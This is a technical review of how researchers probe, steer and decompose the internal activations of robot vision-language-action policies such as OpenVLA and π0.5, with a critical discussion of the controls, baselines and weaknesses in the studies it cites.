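### Fitting a probe

The researcher runs the policy on rollouts or demonstrations and saves each layer's activations at every time step. Most of the studies below average a layer's token vectors into a single vector *h*. The researcher then labels each time step. Object positions and contacts can come from the simulator, the task stage from a rule about the gripper and arm, and progress from the step number.

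For a continuous quantity *y*, a linear probe predicts

*ŷ* = *w · h* + *b*

and ridge regression chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

Σₜ (*yₜ* − *w · hₜ* − *b*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

The last term penalises large weights. OpenVLA's vectors have 4,096 numbers each, so without the penalty a probe could fit almost any labels, even random ones, on a few thousand time steps. For yes-or-no labels, such as whether the robot has grasped the bowl, the probe converts the same weighted sum into a probability.

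The usual score for a continuous quantity is

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *ȳ* is the average label. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

The test data should consist of whole rollouts excluded from the probe's training data. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so if frame 61 is in the training set and frame 62 is in the test set, the probe can succeed on frame 62 by memorizing frame 61. Researchers usually fit a separate probe at each layer and compare the scores. A higher score at a later layer means that the quantity has become easier to read as a weighted sum of the activations, not that the network has gained new information about the scene.

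### A stage probe that follows the clock

A probe can score well for the wrong reason, as this invented example shows. A typical rollout lasts 100 steps, with 40 of approach, 15 of alignment, 10 of grasp, 25 of transport and 10 of release. Each of the four boundaries between stages falls an average of two steps from its usual place. A probe predicts the correct stage at 93% of the time steps in new rollouts.

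A rule that uses only the step number does almost as well. It is wrong only on the steps between a boundary's usual place and its actual one, which are 8 in 100, so it scores 92%. If the arm follows much the same path every time, its position in the image indicates the step number well enough for the activations to support this rule, even if the policy isn't separately tracking time.

Shuffling the labels is a common control, but the result depends on how one shuffles them. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). To test a probe for parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random label and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. *Information-Theoretic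 Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control can be too unlike the real task, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), also about language models, includes a control that suits rollouts better. It shuffles labels only among examples at the same position in a chain of reasoning. The equivalent for a robot is to shuffle stage labels only among rollouts at the same step number. This preserves the link between stage and time but breaks the link between stage and everything else.

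| Test of the stage probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| new rollouts | 93% |
| all labels shuffled together | 40% |
| labels shuffled only within each step number | 92% |
| step number as the only input | 92% |
| bowl moved so that approach takes 20 steps longer | 46% |

With all the labels shuffled, the best strategy is to predict "approach" every time, which is right 40% of the time. The probe's accuracy is 53 points higher than this, but only one point higher than with the within-step shuffle. The last row shows the expected result if the probe predicts the stage from the step number. It would then label the first 40 steps correctly, plus five steps of transport and ten of release, for a total of 55 out of 120. A probe that detected the stage itself would stay near 93%.

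Another baseline fits the same kind of model to the joint readings alone. If the stage labels come from the gripper's opening and the arm's height, those two signals can reproduce the labels perfectly. In a policy that receives proprioception, a stage probe may therefore succeed without using any information from the image.

Images and joint readings also share a good deal of information. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) removed the joint readings from a policy and found that it still matched recorded LIBERO demonstrations about as accurately as the full policy, because the fixed scenes let it estimate the arm's state from the image. Despite this accuracy, its closed-loop success rate on LIBERO-Long was 2.0%, compared with 85.2% for the full policy.

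LIBERO's layouts barely change within a task, so a probe can predict where objects usually are just by identifying the task. Testing on new tasks helps guard against this other shortcut.

### Object and gripper states

*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for facts about objects and actions in OpenVLA's activations. The researchers recorded five successful rollouts of each LIBERO-Spatial task and split the data by rollout. At each of 33 layers, one probe predicted facts about the objects, such as whether the bowl was on the plate. A second predicted facts about the action, such as whether the robot had grasped the bowl or should move towards the plate. Accuracy was above 90% at most layers. The researchers had expected facts about objects to be readable in earlier layers than facts about actions, but found no such pattern.

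An accuracy of 90% is weaker evidence here than it seems. Lu and colleagues discarded facts that were true in under 1% or over 99% of the training frames, but a fact true in 5% of frames would remain, and a probe that always outputs "no" would be correct about it 95% of the time. The tasks also differ only in the positions of two bowls, which the researchers suggest made probing too easy. Probes on the first layer had the same lopsided labels and did much worse, so the later layers must contain additional information that probes can read. But this comparison doesn't show whether the probe for "grasped" detects the state of the bowl or only the time when the grasp usually happens.

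*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* provides stronger evidence of visual information. It studies MolmoBot, a policy whose backbone receives no joint readings. The researchers placed the gripper and the target in many positions in a simulator and tested the probes in simulated houses not used to train them. The probes predicted the gripper's position with an *R*² of 0.92 and the target's with an *R*² of 0.75.

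A probe for contact with the target was 91.3% accurate in ordinary rollouts. It was still well above chance when the researchers suddenly moved the object to cause an early touch or a slip. A probe that relied only on elapsed time would have failed this test.

Distance to the target had two separate representations, one for distances under 15 cm and one for 15 to 70 cm. When the researchers erased the 32 directions most useful for reading the longer distances, the *R*² for those distances fell from 0.84 to nearly zero, but the *R*² for short distances was still 0.71. The main directions for the two ranges were almost perpendicular. In artificial data that encoded distance along a single direction, the same method found nearly parallel directions for the two ranges. A feature that tracks distance during the approach may therefore carry little information about distance during the final alignment.

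In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues probed OpenVLA and three models from the π0 family for the arm's state and for the actions in the data. The *R*² was 0.81 to 1.00 for the arm's position, 0.53 to 0.99 for its orientation, and much lower for the corresponding actions. These scores are slightly optimistic because they come from the best layer for each quantity.

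π0.5 had the highest average for continuous quantities, but the part of it they probed receives the joint state as text, so the probe may simply have recovered an input. OpenVLA's result is more informative about vision. It had only one image and an instruction, yet the *R*² for the arm's position was at least 0.81.

Scores for actions were about a third lower on DROID, a dataset from physical robots, than on LIBERO. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that policies trained on LIBERO learn a rigid mapping from states to actions, and that human-operated demonstrations on real robots are more varied and noisier. In another abstract of the paper, they attribute poor action readings to OpenVLA's architecture, but in the full paper they find that the gap between simulated and real data is larger than any gap between architectures.

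### Steering along a probe's direction

Buurmeijer and colleagues also used probes to change what π0.5 did. Their controller makes the smallest change to the activations that brings the probe's reading into a chosen range. If the reading *ŷ* is above the upper limit *y*₍max₎, the controller adds this vector to every token:

*u* = (*y*₍max₎ − *ŷ*) *w* / ‖*w*‖²

Suppose the probe's weights are (3, 4), its reading is 0.30 and the limit is 0.10. The controller adds −0.20 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.024, −0.032) to the activations, which lowers the reading by 0.20 to 0.10. If the reading is already in range, the controller adds nothing.

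The researchers tested it in 100 simulated rollouts with a wine bottle and in 50 rollouts of each of three tasks on a physical arm. They compared it with the unmodified policy and with instructions that described the preferred behaviour.

| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified π0.5 | Changed instruction | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| grasp the wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| grasp the coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
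| choose the banana over the metal fork | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| choose the glass bowl over the plastic one | 48% | 62% | 100% |

These directions clearly influence behaviour, but the results don't show what they represent. On the physical arm, the researchers fitted the probes to rollouts of the unmodified policy, labelled by how it grasped the mug or which object it chose. A direction that predicts a handle grasp could represent the handle, the angle of the arm's approach or the upcoming finger movement. Pushing the activations along a direction representing any of these might lead to the same grasp.

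### Reading task progress

Task progress is particularly easy to confuse with time, because the usual label is defined by time. At step *t* of a successful rollout that lasts *T* steps, the label is

*ζ* = 1 − *t* / *T*

which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. Consider a timer that knows only the average length μ and guesses 1 − *t*/μ. If the lengths have a standard deviation of *c* times the average, the timer's *R*² is about 1 − 4*c*². With *c* = 0.1 it scores 0.96, and with *c* = 0.2 it scores 0.84.

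In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict task progress from the activations of π0.5 and reached an *R*² of 0.95. They used a version of the policy trained on ten simulated tasks with 500 demonstrations each, and split the data by rollout. Shuffling the labels lowered *R*² sharply, even for more flexible probes. But they shuffled across all time steps, so this control can't distinguish progress from elapsed time.

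As a further control, the researchers fitted a probe to the raw observations from 50 rollouts of one task. On 100 rollouts from outside the training distribution, its *R*² was −2,628, compared with 0.81 for a probe on the activations. The policy evidently makes progress easier to read from its activations than from the raw observations, although a timer would have been a stronger baseline than a linear model of raw inputs. The researchers acknowledge that their label mixes elapsed time with task completion.

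Transfer to new tasks depended heavily on which tasks were used for training. With one training task, the best choice gave an *R*² of 0.39 on the other tasks, while the average choice gave about 0.05. With eight training tasks, the best combination reached 0.85, but the average had levelled off at around 0.37 after three tasks.

When Bhardwaj and colleagues swapped the target's name in the instruction, the probe's output hardly changed. They conclude that the probe was insensitive to language. However, the policy was also insensitive to the swap. The arm still reached for the original fruit in all ten trials with swapped fruit names, so the probe may have been right about the task the policy was performing.

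They could make a probe respond to the swap by training it to output zero progress whenever the instruction didn't match the demonstration, but its *R*² on ordinary instructions was then only 0.33. They also tried to steer π0.5 by moving its activations along the original probe's direction, as if the task were 20% further along. The probes no longer detected the change at the next layer, and the actions did not resemble those from later in the task. This tested only one direction at one layer and strength, so another intervention might still work.

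Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, turned the same idea into a failure monitor. It compares the probe's reading with the progress expected by that step:

*s* = *ζ̂* − (1 − *t* / μ)

If successful rollouts last 100 steps on average, a policy should have 40% of the task left at step 60. If the probe estimates that 70% is left, the score is the difference, 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds its threshold. The probe needs only successful demonstrations for training, and reading it takes about 0.026 milliseconds.

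The researchers tested the monitor on 600 simulated rollouts, half of them failures. They measured AUROC, which is the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random success. Guessing gives 0.5. The monitor reached 0.909 for whole rollouts, compared with 0.930 for the best monitor trained on examples of failure. On tasks left out of training, it reached 0.900. At a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of successful rollouts, it caught 54% of failures by three-quarters of the way through and 64% by the end.

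These results are useful for monitoring, but they are weaker evidence about what the activations contain. If a probe always output 0.5, its score would still rise from 0.1 at step 60 to 1.0 at step 150. If failed rollouts run until the time limit, even this probe would eventually flag many of them. The comparison did not include a monitor based only on elapsed time. The probe does contribute something, because the AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.93 depending on which network's activations it used.

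The researchers ran 20 rollouts of each of six tasks on a physical arm and scored the monitor at individual time steps. They report an average AUROC of 0.78, but the six values in their table average 0.72. The outlier is 0.26, for pouring coffee beans. Its digits may have been transposed, since a value of 0.62 would make the average exactly 0.78.

### Reading the effect of a planned action

The probes so far read out information about the present, but a policy also has to choose between movements based on their effects. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked whether activations also contain the information needed to predict those effects. The linear representation hypothesis, which comes from research on language models, holds that concepts correspond to directions in the activations. Jeong and colleagues argue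 that for a robot, the direction a probe reads must depend on the planned action.

Suppose the arm is about to rise by 5 cm. If the gripper is holding a mug, the mug will rise by 5 cm, and otherwise it will stay where it is. The change in the mug's height is the lift multiplied by a number that is 1 when the mug is in the gripper and 0 when it isn't. No sum of one term for the state and one for the action can give the right answer in every case. Jeong and colleagues therefore used a bilinear probe, which multiplies the two:

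Δ*y* = Σᵢⱼ *Bᵢⱼ zᵢ sⱼ*

Here *z* is a compressed version of the activations, *s* describes the action chunk, and training sets the weights *B*. The description *s* includes each command's total over the chunk and products that depend on the commands' order. "Close, then lift" and "lift, then close" have the same totals but different products, and only the first is likely to raise the mug.

They tested this on OpenVLA-OFT in one LIBERO task with two mugs and two plates. At 404 moments, they executed 32 alternative action chunks in the simulator and recorded where the mugs went. For the change in each mug's coordinates, the bilinear probe had an *R*² of 0.90 to 0.98 on new rollouts. A probe that gave each chunk the same effect in every state scored 0.80 to 0.95. The difference matters most for predicting where a mug ends up:

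| Mug's height after the chunk | Probe of the current state only | With the planned action |
|---|---|---|
| white mug | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| yellow-and-white mug | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The activations evidently contain something close to "this mug would move with the gripper", which is more specific than the stage of the task. This information may not come from the images, because OpenVLA-OFT also receives the joint readings, and the gap between the gripper's fingers can show that it is holding a mug.

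Jeong and colleagues then pushed the activations along several directions and measured the effect on the mugs and the arm. Pushing along the ordinary, static probe's direction moved four of seven quantities the wrong way. For example, it lowered the white mug by 2.2 mm instead of raising it. A direction calculated through the policy's own action-producing layers raised the mug by 12.9 mm, as did a direction calculated from the simulator. But the calculation through the policy's layers finds whichever change in the activations would produce the desired action, so its success shows only that the quantity can be controlled, and the policy may not normally control it this way.

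### Information the policy does not use

A policy can contain accurate information that has no effect on its actions. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, *m* for where the bowl was in training and *o* for where it is now, and the arm's command depends only on *m*. The two are equal in the training scenes, so a probe for the bowl's position scores perfectly with either. After the experimenter moves the bowl, a new probe can still read *o* perfectly, but the arm goes to *m*.

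Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, looked for such a gap between the instruction and the arm. They kept each LIBERO-Object scene unchanged but asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two policies trained to predict future images as well as actions, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. The table gives the share of rollouts in which the arm clearly tried to reach each object.

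| Policy | Newly requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |

On a physical arm, π0.5 attempted the requested object in 10.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 4.2%. The instruction still affected the policies. Replacing it with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Goal from 98.0% to 11.7%. Naming another object in the scene also changed the actions decoded from intermediate layers, but rarely by enough to redirect the arm.

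Ridge probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 identified the newly requested object almost perfectly. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the policies encode the new target but fail to act on it. However, the probes read the average activation of the instruction's own tokens, which include the object's name. A probe can recover "milk" from the tokens of "pick up the milk" with little processing by the policy, and the probes did just as well before the policies' final training. The experiment also used only 60 combinations of scene and target in simulation and 36 on the physical arm. It convincingly shows that the network retains the instruction's content, but not that the network has connected the word "milk" with the carton on the table.

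Their attention map suggests that this connection can be missing. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but the attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which the arm then picked up. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with moved objects are better evidence that information can be present but overridden, because π0.5 reached the moved target more often when they blocked its direct route from instruction to action. Grant and colleagues report that the type of instruction can be read from π0.5's activations even when changing it has little effect on behaviour.

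### From a readable feature to a used one

A good probe result is evidence that a weighted sum of one layer's activations gives the probed quantity in scenes like those tested. To show that the information came from the image, a researcher must also rule out the joint readings as its source, either by probing a network that doesn't receive them or by changing the image while keeping them fixed. The contact probe on MolmoBot comes closest to this standard, because the backbone received no joint readings and the probe still worked when contact came at an unusual time.

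To show that the policy uses the information, researchers must change the activations. Bhardwaj and colleagues define a demanding version of this test in their first paper. If a researcher edits the activations so that a probe's output corresponds to a higher mug, the policy should produce the same action as when the mug really is higher. A change in the action is not enough, because almost any large disturbance would cause one.

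An edit along a probe's direction can fail this test even when the policy uses the information, because the best direction for reading a quantity may not be the one later layers use. Activation patching copies recorded activations from one run into another, so it doesn't require choosing a direction. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used patching and a faster approximation of it on 10,000 recorded LIBERO moments. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction word, such as "left" in "the left plate", had some of the largest estimated effects on the predicted movement, but changed the overall pattern of activations comparatively little. A quantity can therefore strongly influence where the arm goes even if it accounts for very little of the variation in a layer.

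## Sparse autoencoders and features that follow the stages of a grasp

A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions from recorded activations without labels, whereas a probe can find only a quantity that a researcher thought to label. The researcher then works out what each direction responds to. Several directions found this way in π0.5 switch on at particular stages of a grasp, though it is less clear that they are visual.

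### Why single units mix several meanings

Studying a layer's units one at a time is simpler, but it often fails because a single unit tends to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) links polysemanticity to superposition, the idea that a network represents more quantities in a layer than the layer has units by giving each quantity a direction and letting the directions overlap.

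Suppose a layer has two units but represents three quantities: a held bowl along (1, 0), a held mug along (−0.5, 0.87) and a nearby drawer handle along (−0.5, −0.87). If the first unit's value is −0.5, the robot may be holding a mug or may be close to a handle. The second unit's value distinguishes the two cases, so the layer loses no information, but a researcher who looks only at the first unit can't tell them apart. This representation works as long as few of the quantities are present at once.

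### The TopK autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, used a common design called TopK. It first subtracts a typical activation from the vector *x*, centres the result and scales it to length one, giving *x̃*. The encoder, a matrix *W*₍enc₎, then computes one score per feature. The autoencoder keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the others, and any negative ones, to zero:

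*z* = ReLU( TopK( *W*₍enc₎ *x̃* ) )

The decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the learned directions *dⱼ*, each of length one:

*x̂* = Σⱼ *zⱼ dⱼ*

Training minimises the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction after the scaling is undone. Because only *k* features can contribute to each reconstruction, the autoencoder does best when it learns directions that recur in the data.

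In the toy layer, a held mug at strength 2 gives the activation (−1, 1.74). If the encoder uses the three true directions and skips the scaling, the scores are about −1, 2 and −1. With *k* = 1, the autoencoder keeps only the 2 and rebuilds the activation exactly. If a handle is also nearby at strength 1, the activation becomes (−1.5, 0.87) and the scores are about −1.5, 1.5 and 0. The autoencoder then keeps only the 1.5, so it underestimates the mug's strength and misses the handle.

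A feature that is never among the top *k* does not affect the reconstruction, so training never improves it. Swann and colleagues counted a feature as dead after 500 training steps without activity. To revive dead features, they added a second loss, weighted at 1/32, that trains these features to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

Larger dictionaries produced many more dead features, so the researchers gave each π0.5 dictionary only as many features as its layer has units. The backbone's dictionary had 2,048 features, with 100 active at a time. This size is unusual because it prevents the dictionary from giving separate directions to more quantities than the layer has units.

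### Eight features in π0.5

Swann and colleagues trained autoencoders on four layers of π0.5's backbone and four of its action expert. They used 1,693 LIBERO episodes covering 40 tasks, and 2,000 DROID episodes with 1,545 different instructions. At each time step, they averaged each layer's token vectors into one, which discards some information about the stage of the task. In the backbone, this average mixes image, instruction and joint-state tokens, so the resulting features are not necessarily visual.

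To find candidate features, the researchers plotted the most active features under the video of an episode and looked for bursts of activity at recognisable events. They then found the episodes in which each candidate activated most strongly. All eight features below come from layer 5 of the backbone.

| Feature | Dataset | When it is active |
|---|---|---|
| F128 | LIBERO | gripper above the target before a grasp, rising as the object enters and centres in the wrist image |
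| F1129 | LIBERO | at the grasp and again at placement |
| F1902 | LIBERO | during transport, rising roughly linearly towards the goal |
| F445 | LIBERO | near the goal, mostly for the last object |
| F158 | DROID | changes of stage, such as an object coming into the wrist camera's view |
| F165 | DROID | target visible between the open jaws in the wrist image |
| F586 | DROID | pinch grasps of thin objects, at about half strength for wider ones |
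| F399 | DROID | fingers closing, and again at placement |

Elapsed time explains several of these features poorly. F1129 switches on twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. F158 switched on 16 times in an episode where the robot moved eight bottles.

F165 is the feature most likely to be visual. It sometimes activates early in an episode, when the gripper passes over objects before the task has begun. These activations, which Swann and colleagues call spurious, suggest that F165 doesn't just signal an upcoming grasp, because no grasp is about to happen. The joint reading for an open gripper can't explain F165 either, since the gripper is also open for long stretches when the feature is off.

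The evidence for F128 is more mixed. Its activation rises gradually as the object moves to the centre of the wrist camera's view, which suggests that it responds to the image. It also activates again after placement if the arm returns to a position directly above the object, which is evidence against it representing the upcoming grasp. But the arm's pose is similar before the grasp and after placement, so F128 could be responding to the pose instead of the image. Shifting the object sideways under a stationary gripper would distinguish these explanations, because it would change the image but not the pose.

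F1129 and F399 look more like motor features. The most obvious similarity between a grasp and a placement is that the fingers move. π0.5 has no memory of earlier frames, so it cannot detect this movement directly, but a half-open gripper reading or the coming command to open or close could activate these features in both cases. F586 may also depend on the gripper reading. Swann and colleagues suggest that it encodes how far apart the fingers are, and π0.5 receives that number as text. The name "pinch grasp" would be wrong if F586 also activated when the gripper closed without an object.

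F1902 and F445 seem to track progress, but not necessarily by measuring elapsed time. F1902 keeps rising during transport, whereas a feature that meant only "object in the gripper" should stay level. It might reflect the distance to the goal or the time since the grasp, which change together when the arm moves steadily. In tasks with two objects, F445 responds more strongly to the second placement, and Swann and colleagues interpret it as task completion. But by then the first object is already visible at the goal. Starting a rollout with one object in place would show whether the image alone is enough to produce the stronger response.

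### Adding a feature during a rollout

To test whether these features affect behaviour, Swann and colleagues added a feature's direction *d* to the layer's output:

*y*′ = *y* + α*d*

They made this change to every token, from the tenth time step to the end of the rollout. With F128 added, the arm went to the target and hovered above it without picking it up. This happened with a bowl, a moka pot and a can of soup. With F1902 added, the arm skipped the grasp in three tasks and went directly to the goal, in one case pushing the basket out of the way.

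The F1902 result is striking because the arm moved as if it were carrying something, even though the images showed an empty gripper. This could happen whether the direction represents a held object or a movement towards the goal. The F128 result only loosely supports the name "pre-grasp alignment", which would have fitted just as well if the arm had descended and closed its gripper too early. The paper shows these effects in trajectories and videos from a few tasks, but doesn't give success rates.

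Many other features with clear timing had weak or unpredictable effects. The size of the effect also depended on the layer. Random dictionary directions, added at the same strength, moved the arm most in the first layer of the action expert and not at all in the last layer of the backbone. Adding them there probably had no effect because the action expert uses what each backbone layer computes from its input, and nothing uses the last layer's output.

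### General and memorised features

The eight features are not typical. Swann and colleagues call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event across many episodes, and memorised if it responds to one episode, scene or narrow version of a task. They summarised each feature with four numbers:

- episode coverage *c*, the share of episodes in which it is ever active
- onset count *o*, how many times it switches on in an episode, averaged over the episodes where it is active
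- magnitude *a*, its average peak in those episodes
- relative run length *ℓ*, the average length of an active stretch as a fraction of the episode

They then fitted a logistic regression to 30 hand-labelled features, half of them general. For LIBERO, the result was

*P*(general) = σ( −4.20 + 1.89*o* + 1.80*c* + 0.52*a* − 0.36*ℓ* )

where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ). Consider an invented feature that switches on 2.5 times per episode in 95% of episodes, with a magnitude of 0.5 and a run length of 0.1. The sum is −4.20 + 4.73 + 1.71 + 0.26 − 0.04 = 2.46, so the probability is 0.92. The table compares it with an invented feature for a single scene and a real feature, F1939.

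| Feature | *o* | *c* | *a* | *ℓ* | *P*(general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| invented grasp feature | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| invented scene feature | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| F1939 | 1.00 | 0.732 | 0.037 | 0.127 | 0.27 |

The classifier labelled as memorised 97.4% of the LIBERO backbone features, 89.2% of the DROID ones, and 99.6% of those in an OpenVLA model. The researchers also inspected 120 randomly chosen features and judged 95 of them (79%) interpretable. A feature can be both memorised and interpretable, because "interpretable" here only requires that it match an identifiable visual state. A feature that stays on whenever a certain mug is on a certain table meets that requirement, even though it is narrow.

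F1939 shows where the classifier goes wrong. It is active only in the first 20 time steps, regardless of the scene or task, and seems to represent the arm's starting pose. Swann and colleagues consider it general and acknowledge that the classifier misses features of this kind. The equation shows how serious the problem is. A feature that switches on once in every LIBERO episode has a sum of −0.51 before magnitude and run length, so it needs a magnitude of about 1 to count as general. Many stages happen once per rollout, so a perfectly good feature for one of them could fail. (F1939's figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions, which require an activation above 0.1 for an onset, although its average peak is 0.037.)

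The training labels are a further weakness. All 30 came from one layer, and the researchers left out ambiguous features. They also consulted the activation statistics when assigning the labels, so the classifier's perfect cross-validation accuracy partly shows that it can reproduce the labeling rule.

The comparison between datasets is also imperfect because each dataset has its own classifier. With the DROID coefficients, F1939 would have a probability of 0.64 and be classified as general. Some of the difference between 97.4% and 89.2% could therefore come from the classifiers' different coefficients. DROID's greater variety may still explain much of it, and Swann and colleagues consider the comparison between datasets more meaningful than the absolute percentages.

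"Memorised" is also a strong word for what the statistics measure. The DROID policy was trained on about 75,000 episodes, so a feature that appears in one of the 2,000 sampled episodes might appear in nearly 40 of the full set. A feature can also respond to a particular scene without replaying the movements learned there. When the researchers added memorised features during rollouts, some pushed the arm in a fixed direction and others seemed to trigger a remembered sequence.

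### Encoding each token separately

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, argue that the finding of mostly memorised features depends on averaging the tokens and naming features by hand. Their method, MIND, encodes every token separately and chooses names by a fixed rule. It starts from a list of concepts, some about the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others about the next action, such as "gripper closes next". It then measures how well each concept matches a feature's activity:

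precision = (feature active and concept true) / (feature active)

recall = (feature active and concept true) / (concept true)

If a feature is active 200 times and the gripper closes next in 186 of those cases, the precision is 0.93. If there are 1,000 cases in all where the gripper closes next, the recall is 0.19. The rule picks the concept with the highest recall among those that pass minimum values for both precision and recall. A name counts only if it passes again on new episodes, with a precision of at least 0.9.

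In OpenVLA, names for states and upcoming actions remained valid from new starting positions and on a task that MIND had never used. The same rule gave no names when applied to the network's raw units, random directions, shuffled labels or an untrained copy of the policy. In π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, raw units matched some movement concepts, but the autoencoder's advantage over them was larger for states than for movements.

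These tests are a clear improvement on naming features by eye. They don't refute Swann and colleagues' percentages, since a dictionary can contain many general features and still consist mostly of narrow ones. The rule also doesn't fully separate the possible readings of a feature. "Bowl grasped" and "gripper stays closed next" are true at nearly the same moments, so both could pass, and the choice of name would depend on a small difference in recall. On a physical arm, some features named for holding a pot lid activated briefly in attempts where the robot never grasped the lid.

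Ahmed and colleagues also held named features at a high value during simulated rollouts. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement concepts, raising the share of such steps from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, it had the opposite effect. Holding the feature for movement along +*x* at a high value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, whereas random features gave 48%. The policy evidently depends on this feature, but a feature can push the arm opposite to the movement it predicts. Jeong and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they shifted OpenVLA-OFT's activations along a probe's direction.

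Encoding tokens separately still leaves each feature with only one number, which is poorly suited to representing a quantity like the gripper's position in space. An autoencoder tends to divide such a quantity among several features, each active in one region. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces single features with blocks of three numbers that switch on together. The researchers trained both the single-feature and block versions on about 52 million separate token activations. In one VLA, a single block represented both the gripper's opening and which side of it an image patch showed, while the ordinary autoencoder used a separate feature for each side. F128 could likewise be part of a larger representation of the gripper's position relative to the object.

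Another feature in the same work, on π0.5's image tokens, varied with the gripper's position in space. It was active mainly on otherwise unused tokens, which the policy seemed to use as storage. A feature on an image token therefore doesn't necessarily represent the corresponding part of the image.

The most relevant block for grasping, in layer 9 of π0.5, became active after failed grasps. The researchers used it to find these failures in DROID, then retrained the policy so that it did not learn from the actions in those segments, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens. They then closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the policy took to reopen it. The average time rose from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds after they removed a similar number of random segments. (The paper's text gives a rise from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds, which supports the same conclusion.)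 The retrained policy still completed all 20 ordinary trials.

This links the feature to recovery from a missed grasp without editing any activations. It doesn't show whether the policy detects the miss from the image, the joint reading, or both, because an empty gripper differs from a full one in each.

### Policies that also predict the future

If features follow the stages of a task, some might become active before the stage they represent. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) looked for such features in three VLAs and four world-action models, which learn to predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. They divided general features into reactive ones, which follow the current stage, and predictive ones, which carry information about a later state or action. A classifier trained on hand-labelled examples sorted the remaining features, using Swann and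 colleagues' four measures and three new ones.

One of the new measures is the cosine similarity between a feature's direction and the network's activations at later steps, averaged over the times when the feature is active. The table shows the results for activations that represent the current scene.

| Policy and benchmark | Memorised | Reactive | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 64.1% | 34.7% | 1.2% |
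| LingBot-VA, LIBERO | 10.3% | 72.7% | 17.0% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA, RoboTwin | 70.3% | 11.5% | 18.2% |

LingBot-VA generates future images before choosing an action. In the activations for those images, 53.2% of its LIBERO features counted as predictive. In plots of individual rollouts, predictive features tended to activate before or across changes of stage, while reactive features activated mostly during the grasp and the carry.

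LingBot-VA's low share of memorised features on LIBERO may not be very meaningful, because a feature can reach high coverage more easily when there are fewer tasks. The available version of LingBot-VA covered only LIBERO's ten long tasks, while π0.5 ran on all four suites. On RoboTwin, where both policies ran on the same 50 tasks, the gap in memorised features was much smaller, but the difference in predictive features remained.

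Mai and colleagues' figure for π0.5 on LIBERO is also far below Swann and colleagues' 97.4%. The two studies used different layers, measures and labelled examples, so their figures depend on the method as well as the policy.

It is also unclear whether "predictive" features concern the future. In FastWAM, a world-action model, similarity to later activations was higher for the learned directions than for random ones, and it fell when the researchers shuffled the time steps. But it stayed about the same when they reversed time. A feature for something that changes slowly, such as the layout of the table, would resemble the past and the future equally. Mai and colleagues therefore describe these features as associated with better behaviour, not as causing it.

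### Would a random dictionary look as good?

One way to check a dictionary is to retrain it from different random seeds. Swann and colleagues did this with seven seeds and found similar timing among the strongest features of one episode. Mai and colleagues found the same with five seeds and two policies. Ahmed and colleagues compared a whole set of named features and found that two OpenVLA dictionaries shared 81% to 83% of them. The named features are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one training run, but their recurrence doesn't show that the policy uses them.

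Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a harder comparison on language models. They set parts of the autoencoder to random values, fixed or restricted those parts, and trained the rest. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and worked about as well for editing the model's output. The researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. TopK autoencoders recovered 43% of the directions and three other designs only 7% to 9%, although all explained 71% of the variation.

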